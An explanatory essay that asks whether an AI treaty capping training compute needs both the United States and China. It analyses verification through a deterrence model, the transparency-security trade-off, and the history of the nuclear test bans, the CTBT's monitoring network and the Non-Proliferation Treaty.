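# Whether an AI treaty needs both the United States and China, and what verification can do about their mistrust

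## Why the two leading powers and verification are thought to matter

An AI treaty would be a binding agreement between states to restrict how governments, companies and laboratories build or use artificial intelligence. Many proposals for the most capable systems assume that a limit will fail unless the United States and China both accept it. They also assume that neither country will accept a limit without verification, which means collecting and judging evidence on whether the other side is keeping its commitments.

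The proposals differ widely in what they would restrict. The most ambitious would limit training runs, which produce AI models and often take weeks on thousands of chips. The compute, or processing power, used in training is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap training at FLOP thresholds and track AI chips. The goal is to delay superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields, until it can be developed without the risk of catastrophe.

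Other rules would apply once a model exists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule requiring developers to test how far a new model eases access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying the model widely. Rules on military use govern what armies do with a model rather than the model itself. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) describes one example, a US-led political declaration on human oversight and respect for international law that 55 countries have endorsed. Daley, in War on the Rocks, considers a looser agreement without any caps, under which Washington and Beijing would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, so that both could keep building without being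 caught off guard.

A state that signs a treaty announces only that it intends to join. It becomes a party, and is legally bound, once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty has entered into force. Entry into force usually requires ratification by a set number of states. Some treaties require ratification by every state on a named list, which gives each of those states a veto. States can also take confidence-building measures without a treaty. These are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or a notification, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting capability.

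### What "effective" can mean

People who disagree about whether a treaty could be effective without the United States or China often mean different things by "effective." Suppose forty states ban training runs above some threshold and all of them comply. The treaty has changed its parties' behavior if at least some of them would otherwise have trained such models, which is doubtful for most countries today. It may not have changed the outcome for the world if the laboratories closest to superintelligence are in states that did not join. Over years, it may also set a norm that outsiders follow without joining, because their allies, customers or publics come to expect it. This last effect is the hardest to establish, since an outsider may hold back for other reasons.

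*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) classifies treaties differently, by what the negotiators want: disarmament, stability or advantage. Scholars dispute which aim is right, while policymakers have usually pursued several at once, as the Nixon administration did in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A treaty can make a rivalry more stable without removing any weapons. It can also succeed for one side because it constrains the other, which is a problem for an AI treaty. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not agree to a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place. A cap that froze the present gap might look like success to Washington but give China no reason to sign.

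### The case for needing both powers

The simplest argument for the importance of the United States and China is that they have most of the world's AI compute and produce most of its notable models. *Geopolitics of AI*, a regularly updated set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and no more than one from any other place. Dror Poleg finds that the two countries account for nearly all the compute used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's database.

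The two countries are far from equal in computing power, though. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that serves as the usual unit. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028, a rise of about three quarters. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that rate it would grow nearly sixfold over the same period. Domestic chips will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggled chips made up perhaps a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025, though the range around that estimate is wide.

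On hardware alone, then, the argument is strong for the United States and rather weak for China. A treaty with every country except China would reach about 90% of the compute, and the 18% or so outside both countries is more than China's own share. But China is hard to leave out because its models follow so closely. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, but Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average (the range is four to 14). The gap may now be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in late November 2026 that it could reach nine months, as Washington tightens the rules on renting out chips in Asia and American laboratories make it harder to train rival models on the outputs of theirs (distillation).

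The shorter a country's lead in AI, the less time it can stop development without being overtaken. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, calls on developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. But in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the essay also warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, put that lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Baker and colleagues describe a more general worry that if a carelessly built system could arm terrorists or escape control, a state that is cautious alone may lose a great deal and do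 little to reduce the danger, because the same system can be built elsewhere.

All of this assumes that Chinese laboratories would keep their speed if American ones slowed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, disputes that assumption. American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of some 13 months. The article argues that the lead is roughly half that because Chinese laboratories train on American models' outputs, buy the same training data later at a fraction of the price, and skip experiments that others have already run. They would benefit less from following American laboratories if those laboratories slowed. The article concludes that the United States could restrict its own laboratories' inputs without China signing a treaty, and that it would give up part of its lead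 but probably keep some.

The estimate of how much drafting is worth rests on little evidence, but the mechanism is plausible, and it weakens the claim that any American restraint needs a treaty. It weakens that claim less for a long halt, because a follower with nothing to copy still moves forward, and a 13-month lead will not survive a stop of several years. Zilan Qian's own objection is psychological. People in Washington told Qian that a bigger lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, but none could say how big. If no lead ever feels large enough, better chip controls will not end the demand for Chinese participation.

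If one country caps AI training and another does not, companies also have a reason to move the work, and their staff have a reason to follow. Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay there to work. Researchers evidently go where conditions suit them, though neither figure isolates the effect of regulation. Data centres are harder to move, so for now losing researchers seems the more realistic fear. The United States hosts more than ten times as many data centres as any other country, and a laboratory that left for China would find chips already in short supply.

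The argument that a treaty needs both countries applies to treaties that try to change the world outcome by restricting a capability that either gives its owner an advantage or endangers everyone regardless of who builds it. A cap on training runs is the clearest case. A ban on releasing dangerous models also needs China, less because of its share of compute than because most Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to download. A ban without them might delay the danger by half a year. Whether the argument applies to military rules depends on the rule. A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons may be worth keeping even if a rival breaks it, but giving up a weapon that wins battles is harder to justify unless the rival does the same. The argument has little bearing on rules for how a government uses AI on its own citizens, or on attempts to build a norm first and recruit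 the great powers later.

### When checking makes a deal stable

Suppose both powers do join. Each must still decide, month after month, whether to keep the deal. Let keeping it be worth *c* to a state, undetected cheating *w* and detected cheating *d*, where *w* is larger than *c* and *c* is larger than *d*. If the other side detects cheating in time with probability *p*, then cheating is worth on average

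*pd* + (1 − *p*)*w*

and the state does better to comply when *c* is larger than this. Rearranged, the condition is

*p* > (*w* − *c*) / (*w* − *d*).

With *w* = 10, *c* = 6 and *d* = 2, the threshold is 4/8, or one half. A state that expects to get caught more than half the time has no reason to cheat, so the treaty can hold even if inspectors miss many violations. The other side must also expect to get caught more often than its own threshold, which may be different.

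Detection must come in time for the other side to respond before the cheater gets what it wanted. If the evidence turns up after a state has finished the forbidden model and used it, the state has already gained *w*.

Now make the prize for winning the race larger and leave the other two values alone.

| Value of undetected cheating (*w*) | Detection needed (*p*) | Chance of escape the deal can bear |
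|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 78% | 22% |
| 50 | 92% | 8% |
| 100 | 96% | 4% |

As the prize grows, the threshold approaches 100% but never reaches it. A more valuable deal or a harsher penalty lowers it. In the first row, the threshold falls from 50% to 25% if the deal is worth 8 instead of 6, or to 20% if a harsher penalty lowers *d* to −10. Even with a prize of 100, a penalty of −100 would lower the threshold to 47%, but it is hard to see who could impose that on a nuclear-armed state, especially one that had just won the race.

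American officials have described the prize in terms that belong at the bottom of the table. "Whoever wins AI, wins," President Trump said, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* sets both remarks beside a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In that model too, a larger advantage for the winner shrinks the room for agreement. The model has four possible outcomes:

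- both players pause;
- both race;
- the leader pauses while the laggard sprints;
- both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will exploit it.

Verification is the natural remedy only for the last of these. Daley makes the related point in War on the Rocks that a leader who expects a lasting and decisive lead has no reason to accept even mutual warning, and that no inspection scheme can create one.

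Fear of the technology, by contrast, makes cheating less attractive. If a state thinks a secretly built superintelligence is equally likely to gain it 100 or to escape control and lose it 100, undetected cheating is worth nothing on average. That is less than the 6 it gets from keeping the deal, so it will comply even without inspectors. According to the newspaper, the laggard in the Leuven model similarly stops sprinting when it comes to see catastrophe as worse, while cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. Each government's beliefs about the danger could therefore matter as much as its inspectors' ability to detect cheating.

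### Why arms control is rare

States mostly arm without agreed limits, even though *p* in the arithmetic above can always be raised. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, detection would be nearly certain, and any deal worth having should hold. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes the rarity of such limits to the drawbacks of raising *p*.

The model has two states, one that may arm and one that may monitor it. In each period the arming state can pay a cost *k* for a chance λ of acquiring the new weapon. If it tries and fails, the monitoring state notices the attempt with probability τ, which depends on its spies and satellites if the arming state stays closed. Letting visitors in raises τ, but they may also learn things that would help their side in a war or an arms race, such as where to aim or whom to recruit.

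A deal then has to meet two conditions. The first is the transparency requirement: monitoring must be good enough that secret cheating does not pay. In the model's terms,

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

This is the earlier inequality with more variables. Here δ discounts the future, and *S* is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming or conflict. *W* is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once it had the weapon, and *V* is what it would get if the deal collapsed. The left side is the reward a cheating state would lose if caught, multiplied by the chance of detection. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost.

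The security requirement, by contrast, limits how open the arming state can be. If it reveals too much, the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than keep the deal. A treaty with inspectors is possible only if the least openness that satisfies the first requirement is no greater than the most that the security requirement allows. The conflict between the two requirements is called the transparency-security trade-off.

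One surprising result is that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing of military use, however strong the temptation to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, cheating leads to the same sequence of events as having no deal, so neither side loses anything by trying a deal. On this account, a huge prize for winning at AI would rule out a treaty only by requiring inspections so thorough that they reveal too much of military use.

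Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three groups of cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to revive them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence could not determine from outside whether the programmes had stopped; it had learned of much of Iraq's earlier concealment only through the chance defection of Saddam's son-in-law. The inspections never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count. In the third group, the US-Soviet negotiations, the two sides likewise limited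 mostly what each could see for itself.

Coe and Vaynman picked these cases for their variety, and the races involved make up almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. That percentage measures the size of the races, not the share of failures that the trade-off caused. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks can block a treaty mainly because the trade-off has already ruled out the inspections that would satisfy them. That seems right for Iraq, but less obviously so for a government that wants superiority and would turn down a perfectly verifiable deal.

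Many verification terms describe ways to manage the trade-off. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote collection, which need no help from the other side. An on-site inspection brings foreign or international inspectors into a facility covered by the agreement. A challenge inspection is one made at short notice because someone suspects a violation. Managed access is the set of rules that lets inspectors check compliance while the host shields unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment or restricting inspectors' routes.

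Coe and Vaynman also say the trade-off is worse when activities are small, quick or easy to mistake for civilian ones, and when sites hold other secrets. AI has some of these features but not others. Epoch AI studied Horinger from the outside, using satellite images of cooling towers and parked cars, company statements and data on chip supply to date the opening of individual buildings and estimate their power use. This evidence doesn't show whether the chips are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. To find out, someone has to look inside a site that may also serve intelligence agencies or hold a company's most valuable code. Daley adds that in AI the familiar problems of verification aggravate one another, so progress on one can make another worse.

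### Checks within a state and checks between rivals

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two traditions of nuclear verification that differ in purpose and in who does the judging. Writers on AI often treat the two as one when they borrow from nuclear verification.

Checks within a state are meant to detect the diversion of civilian technology to forbidden uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards to civilian nuclear programmes to confirm that they remain civilian, and aims to detect in good time if a country diverts enough material for a bomb. A state is in noncompliance if it refuses safeguards or inspectors catch it violating them. For AI, inspectors would check whether a data centre that supposedly serves hospitals or chatbots is secretly being used for forbidden training.

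Rival governments use verification to check whether the other side is keeping an agreement, such as a limit on missiles or a ban on nuclear tests. Verification has no standard form. The two sides write a protocol, and each judges whether what it observes is consistent with the agreement. Some protocols have been very intrusive, as under the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and some work entirely at a distance, like the sensor network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

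Verifying a cap on AI training would probably involve both of the tasks that Baker and colleagues describe: checking that declared uses of large-scale compute match their owners' descriptions, and checking that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. For the first task, an international agency could compare a company's logs with its declared training run, much as nuclear inspectors check that declared material has not been diverted. It could do this in any country that hosts large numbers of chips. The second task could require the United States and China to search for secret military clusters on each other's territory, and neither is likely to leave the judgement to an agency. Better monitoring tools would help with both tasks, but Panda and McKeon caution that the main obstacles to robust nuclear verification have been domestic and international politics, and they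 expect the same for AI.

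## The nuclear test bans: a dispute over inspections and a treaty that waits for the great powers

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. They failed, and the most visible dispute was over how many times a year inspectors could visit Soviet territory. The three governments settled for a treaty that left out underground tests. A treaty covering every kind of test followed in 1996, but it has not entered into force because nine of the states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

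### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Radioactive fallout created public pressure for a ban. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one man. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, trace the technical arguments that followed. Experts from both blocs agreed that distant instruments could detect tests in the air or the sea from their sound waves, radio waves and debris. But a bomb buried deep enough gives off only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

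In 1958 seismologists had one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. An earthquake should make it first move down at some of them. But the first wave often emerges from the background noise so gradually that nobody can tell which way the ground moved first. Western delegates also worried about fraud, since a host country could make an upward movement register as downward by switching a few wires.

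That summer a conference of experts in Geneva nonetheless recommended a network of 160 to 170 land stations. The experts expected the network to identify 90% of events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to check the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100. These estimates rested on a single contained underground test, a 1.7-kiloton shot in Nevada the year before.

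The outlook worsened after more Nevada tests in October 1958, when American negotiators reported that the network would be reliable only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Then Albert Latter of RAND, an American research institute, described decoupling, a way to muffle a test. If a bomb goes off in a large enough cavity, the surrounding rock springs back instead of deforming permanently, and the seismic signal shrinks. Latter thought it could shrink 300-fold, while a US government panel thought tenfold was more likely. Soviet delegates asked why a country that was serious about a ban would work out how to evade one.

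Meanwhile all three countries had stopped testing, without a treaty or inspectors. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the pause held for nearly three years, until Moscow resumed testing in September 1961. One of its stated reasons was that France, which had never joined the pause, had begun testing in 1960. Richards and Zavales call that a pretext, since the Soviets had obviously been preparing their tests for some time during the pause. Washington, by contrast, had not even let its weapons laboratories buy cable, in case that looked like preparation.

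### Three inspections or seven

The two sides had by then begun to bargain over an annual quota of inspections on Soviet soil. Time's chronology of the talks, Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) and a press report in Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* together give this sequence:

| Date | Washington's request | Moscow's offer |
|---|---|---|
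| August 1960 | 20 a year | 3 |
| November 1961 | up to 20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | reportedly 30 over seven years | a hint that even 2 or 3 might be withdrawn |

Khrushchev returned to offering two or three inspections after the Cuban missile crisis, and a misunderstanding may have played a part. He believed that the US negotiator Arthur Dean had mentioned two to four, but Dean told Kennedy that he had mentioned only eight to ten. In January 1963 Khrushchev wrote that inspection was in general unnecessary and that he had accepted a quota only to reach agreement. His government had long suspected that the West wanted to use inspectors as spies, an example of the transparency-security trade-off.

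The number of inspections the United States asked for fell as the data improved. New research cut the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and only 10 to 15 events of that size would remain unidentified. If inspectors had chosen among these at random, three visits would have covered 20 to 30% of them, and seven 47 to 70%. With a detection threshold of one half, as in the first example in the previous section, seven visits might deter a single secret test, but three would not.

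But a weapons programme usually needs several tests. A state that tested once a year for five years, with a 25% chance of discovery each time, would have a 76% chance of getting caught at least once. This assumes that inspectors who went to the right place would find proof, which was far from certain. Even so, the difference between three and seven inspections seems to have mattered less than the deadlock over it would suggest.

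Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, saw ways to close the gap over inspections. In his 1963 *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, he wrote that Washington had already considered falling back to five or six. He suggested accepting Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and adding two or three for the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka alone. These remote areas held few military secrets, and about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes, a source of ambiguous signals, occurred there. Wiesner could not tell, though, whether Khrushchev was bargaining hard, could not go above three for domestic reasons, or did not want a ban at all.

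Kennedy also needed two thirds of the US Senate to approve a treaty, and Richards and Zavales think a comprehensive ban would probably have fallen short even if the two sides had agreed on a number of inspections. In July 1963 Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, without insisting on a pause in underground tests. The American envoy in Moscow briefly sought a full ban, then accepted the offer. The Limited Test Ban Treaty has no inspectors or monitoring body, because the parties assumed that their national technical means would be enough.

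The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the United States kept up an extensive programme of underground tests. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of nuclear weapons.

### The countries that stayed out

France and China refused to sign. France thought its arsenal still needed atmospheric tests, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964, a year after the treaty. Both went on testing in the atmosphere for years before stopping, and China conducted the last atmospheric test by any country in 1980.

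France and China never joined the treaty but eventually moved their nuclear tests underground. This is weak evidence that a treaty can influence states outside it, because both countries could keep improving their weapons through underground tests, and China took 17 years to make the change. The treaty was also useful without them, but some AI limits would not be useful with countries left out. Every test added to the fallout, so the world was better off once the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere, whatever France and China did. If the fear is that one uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, a single country outside an AI treaty may be enough to cause it.

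### Who decides what is adequate

By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests from abroad about as well as Washington had wanted in 1963. They had learned to tell earthquakes from explosions by comparing the waves that travel along the Earth's surface with those that travel through its interior. When the interior waves are equally strong, an earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large as an explosion's. In 1959 the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like 5-kiloton explosions, but the true number turned out to be roughly zero.

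The two governments disagreed over inspections that, in hindsight, they would hardly have needed for tests of that size. They could not have known this in 1963, and much of what was learned later came from recording tests that a full ban would have prevented. Small or decoupled explosions also remained hard to identify.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) summarises Nancy Gallagher's argument, from her history of the politics of nuclear verification, that even good data would not have settled how much risk the negotiators should accept. The detection limits of instruments and the difficulty of evasion narrow the range of reasonable positions, and politicians then decide which of the remaining risks they can accept. Decoupling, which means muffling a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, was a real physical effect. Opponents of a ban assumed the easiest conditions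 for a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as disqualifying, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret.

The American positions of 1963 support Gallagher's view. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records disagreement within the Kennedy administration about how many inspections were necessary. The government's request also fell from 20 to seven in three years, partly because the data improved and partly because it wanted a deal after the Cuban crisis. What happened was closer to the Soviet view, argued since 1959, that the number was a political matter. The West had wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically.

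The science still mattered a good deal. If seismologists had been able to tell explosions from earthquakes in 1963, opponents of a ban would have lost one of their best arguments, though they might have found others.

### Technical work before agreement

Scientists later did much of this sorting while no comprehensive treaty was in sight. The Group of Scientific Experts, seismologists and other specialists who met in Geneva, spent two decades developing and testing ideas that went into the 1996 treaty's monitoring system. When negotiators started work in 1994, they did not have to invent a network under political pressure, as the experts of 1958 had. Daley recommends similar joint testing for AI, but doubts that AI can wait two decades.

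The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 dealt with a narrower problem. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but under President Reagan it was stuck in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts. Geology made such arguments hard to resolve from a distance. An explosion at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan sends out a stronger signal than an equal one in Nevada. Richards and Zavales give a formula for each site, where *m* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons:

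Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons, which the treaty allowed, would register at about magnitude 6.1. Anyone who read that signal with the Nevada formula would put the yield at about 470 kilotons, three times the limit.

In the experiment, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site from close by. The two governments ratified the treaty in 1990. Relations between them had warmed by then, so the measurements were not the only reason for ratification, but they gave both governments a shared set of data to work from. Panda and McKeon likewise advise AI researchers to prepare the technical work now, even while a political opening seems unlikely.

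### Forty-four required members

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions everywhere. It takes effect only once 44 named states, chosen because they had nuclear weapons or the potential to build them, have all ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine that are missing:

- the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified;
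- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed;
- Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023.

The rule protects each nuclear power from being bound while a rival stays free, but it also lets any one of 44 states keep the treaty from entering into force. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in the summer of 2026, which brought entry into force no closer. Even if the United States and China both ratified, North Korea alone could still block the treaty.

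The rule also lets a country cite another's failure to ratify as a reason for its own. Russia said it withdrew its ratification to match the United States, which has never ratified. An AI treaty that required both the United States and China would depend on far fewer countries, but either one could hold it up in the same way.

Even so, testing has almost stopped. Countries set off about 2,000 nuclear explosions between 1945 and 1996, and fewer than 12 since. All the declared ones since then were by India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which had signed. The treaty probably helped somewhat, because a test would now break a norm that almost every government has endorsed. But the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before negotiations on the treaty began. The largest nuclear powers also had decades of test data by then, so they gave up less by stopping than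 they would have in 1963.

### A network without inspectors

The treaty's monitoring network also operates, even though the treaty has not entered into force. The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, runs the network, which will have 337 facilities when complete, and had certified 307 of them by February 2026. Some facilities record seismic waves, some detect sound in the air and the oceans, and others sample the air for radioactive material. The seismic network has 50 primary stations that send data continuously and 120 auxiliary stations that send it on request.

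The CTBTO's monitoring network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the organization's head, Robert Floyd (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026). The network detected all six tests that North Korea declared. At a known test site, where analysts can compare a new signal with old ones, the limit may be as low as a few tonnes, according to a report cited in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026).

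In Chernenko's November 2026 interview *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, Floyd said that Russia runs 32 of the facilities and still sends their data to Vienna, three years after it withdrew its ratification. The CTBTO cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force, so for now it can only rehearse inspections. At the time of the interview, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were practising one in Namibia.

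### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 the US arms control official Thomas DiNanno told a Geneva conference that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had hidden it by decoupling, a way of muffling the seismic signal from an explosion. According to Liang, the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for American tests.

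Floyd replied the same day that the network had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test. Eleven days later, in a more detailed statement, Floyd (2026) reported two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time the Americans had given. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) compares the two statements. They are compatible, since the instruments had recorded something too weak for analysts to identify. The estimated positions of the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, though estimates for such faint events can be very inaccurate.

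*US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that another US official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the magnitude as 2.75 and saw "very little possibility" of anything but an explosion. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the charge. It found a wave pattern consistent with an explosion, but warned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw no unusual activity in satellite images of the Chinese test site.

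If the event was a bomb, the formula for Kazakhstan, a rough guide at so small a size, converts its magnitude of 2.75 to a yield of about 5 tonnes of TNT. A 2012 report by the US National Academies, which Liang cites, estimates that a cavity in rock would make the yield look 20 to 40 times smaller. If the bomb went off in such a cavity, its true yield would be 100 to 200 tonnes. Tests of that size can help a country improve its warhead designs.

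Neutral data confirmed that something happened at the stated time and that its signal was tiny, but did not establish its cause or settle the dispute. Each side then used the uncertainty to support the view it already held. Yeaw called the treaty a "fig leaf" because its network cannot identify small tests from which a country can still learn. Floyd argued that the treaty already provides the tools to address smaller explosions, and that governments need only bring it into force to use them. Inspectors in 2020 might have found physical evidence, but Washington only made the charge public almost six years later, and China could have refused to cooperate.

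The accusation is already part of the American case for testing again. President Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would resume tests "on an equal basis" with others. DiNanno told the Senate in March 2026 that the alleged foreign tests put the United States at an intolerable disadvantage, but that it had made no decision on a testing programme, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reported that in October Washington had still not made clear whether it would set off nuclear explosions. A Russian diplomat warned in November that Moscow would answer any American test with proportionate measures, according to Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026).

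Washington has also tried to improve detection. On 30 September 2026 the US nuclear weapons agency set off a large chemical explosion underground in Nevada, an experiment that NNSA (2026) says was meant to help it spot low-yield tests. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects it to the charge against China. Better sensors may leave fewer events in doubt, but they will not replace on-site inspections.

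The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) proposes that the nuclear powers agree on confidence-building measures at their old test sites without waiting for the missing ratifications. The association and other experts made a similar proposal in 2005, and some governments dismissed it as premature.

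## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, five years after the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Unlike the test bans, it has inspectors working in its member countries every day, so people who want an international agency for AI often start from it. But those inspectors mostly check countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, and don't check whether the United States, Russia and China keep promises to one another.

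### The 1968 bargain

The treaty divides its parties into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so they count as nuclear-weapon states. They promise not to help anyone else get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspections, and in return gets help with peaceful nuclear technology. Many of these countries called the arrangement unfair from the start. Argentine critics described it as "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

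The treaty could not enter into force until the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 other states had ratified it, which took until 1970. France and China therefore could not block it, and both stayed out until 1992. France said it would act as though it had joined, while China denounced the treaty as a superpower monopoly.

The absence of France and China from the treaty did some harm. In the 1970s France agreed to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants for extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel, but gave up both sales under American pressure. China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s, and a design of Chinese origin turned up in Libya two decades later. Still, the treaty gained most of its members in those years.

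Complaints about unequal treatment have continued since the Cold War ended. The parties hold a review conference about every five years, and the one that ended in May 2026 was the third in a row to fail. According to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the chair cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles and still could not get consensus. A failed conference doesn't change any legal obligations, but it makes it harder to ask countries without nuclear weapons to accept stricter inspections, particularly when China is expanding its arsenal and France has announced that it will enlarge its own.

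### Why so few countries built the bomb

In 1963 Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Nine have them today. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, and that only North Korea has ever withdrawn.

Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, two specialists in nuclear policy, doubt that the treaty is the main reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. In a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay on the trouble with comparing AI to nuclear weapons, they argue that pressure from the superpowers, and sometimes cost, often did more than international institutions. South Korea and Taiwan dropped early weapons programmes because the United States offered protection and access to its market, and threatened to withdraw military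 support. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies, and South Africa dismantled six finished warheads as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb because they wanted it enough to withstand the pressure.

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, showed that a country aligned with neither superpower could build a bomb. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a loosely coordinated response by the two superpowers. The United States renewed its security guarantees to allies that went without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. Both could threaten to withdraw protection that their allies could not replace.

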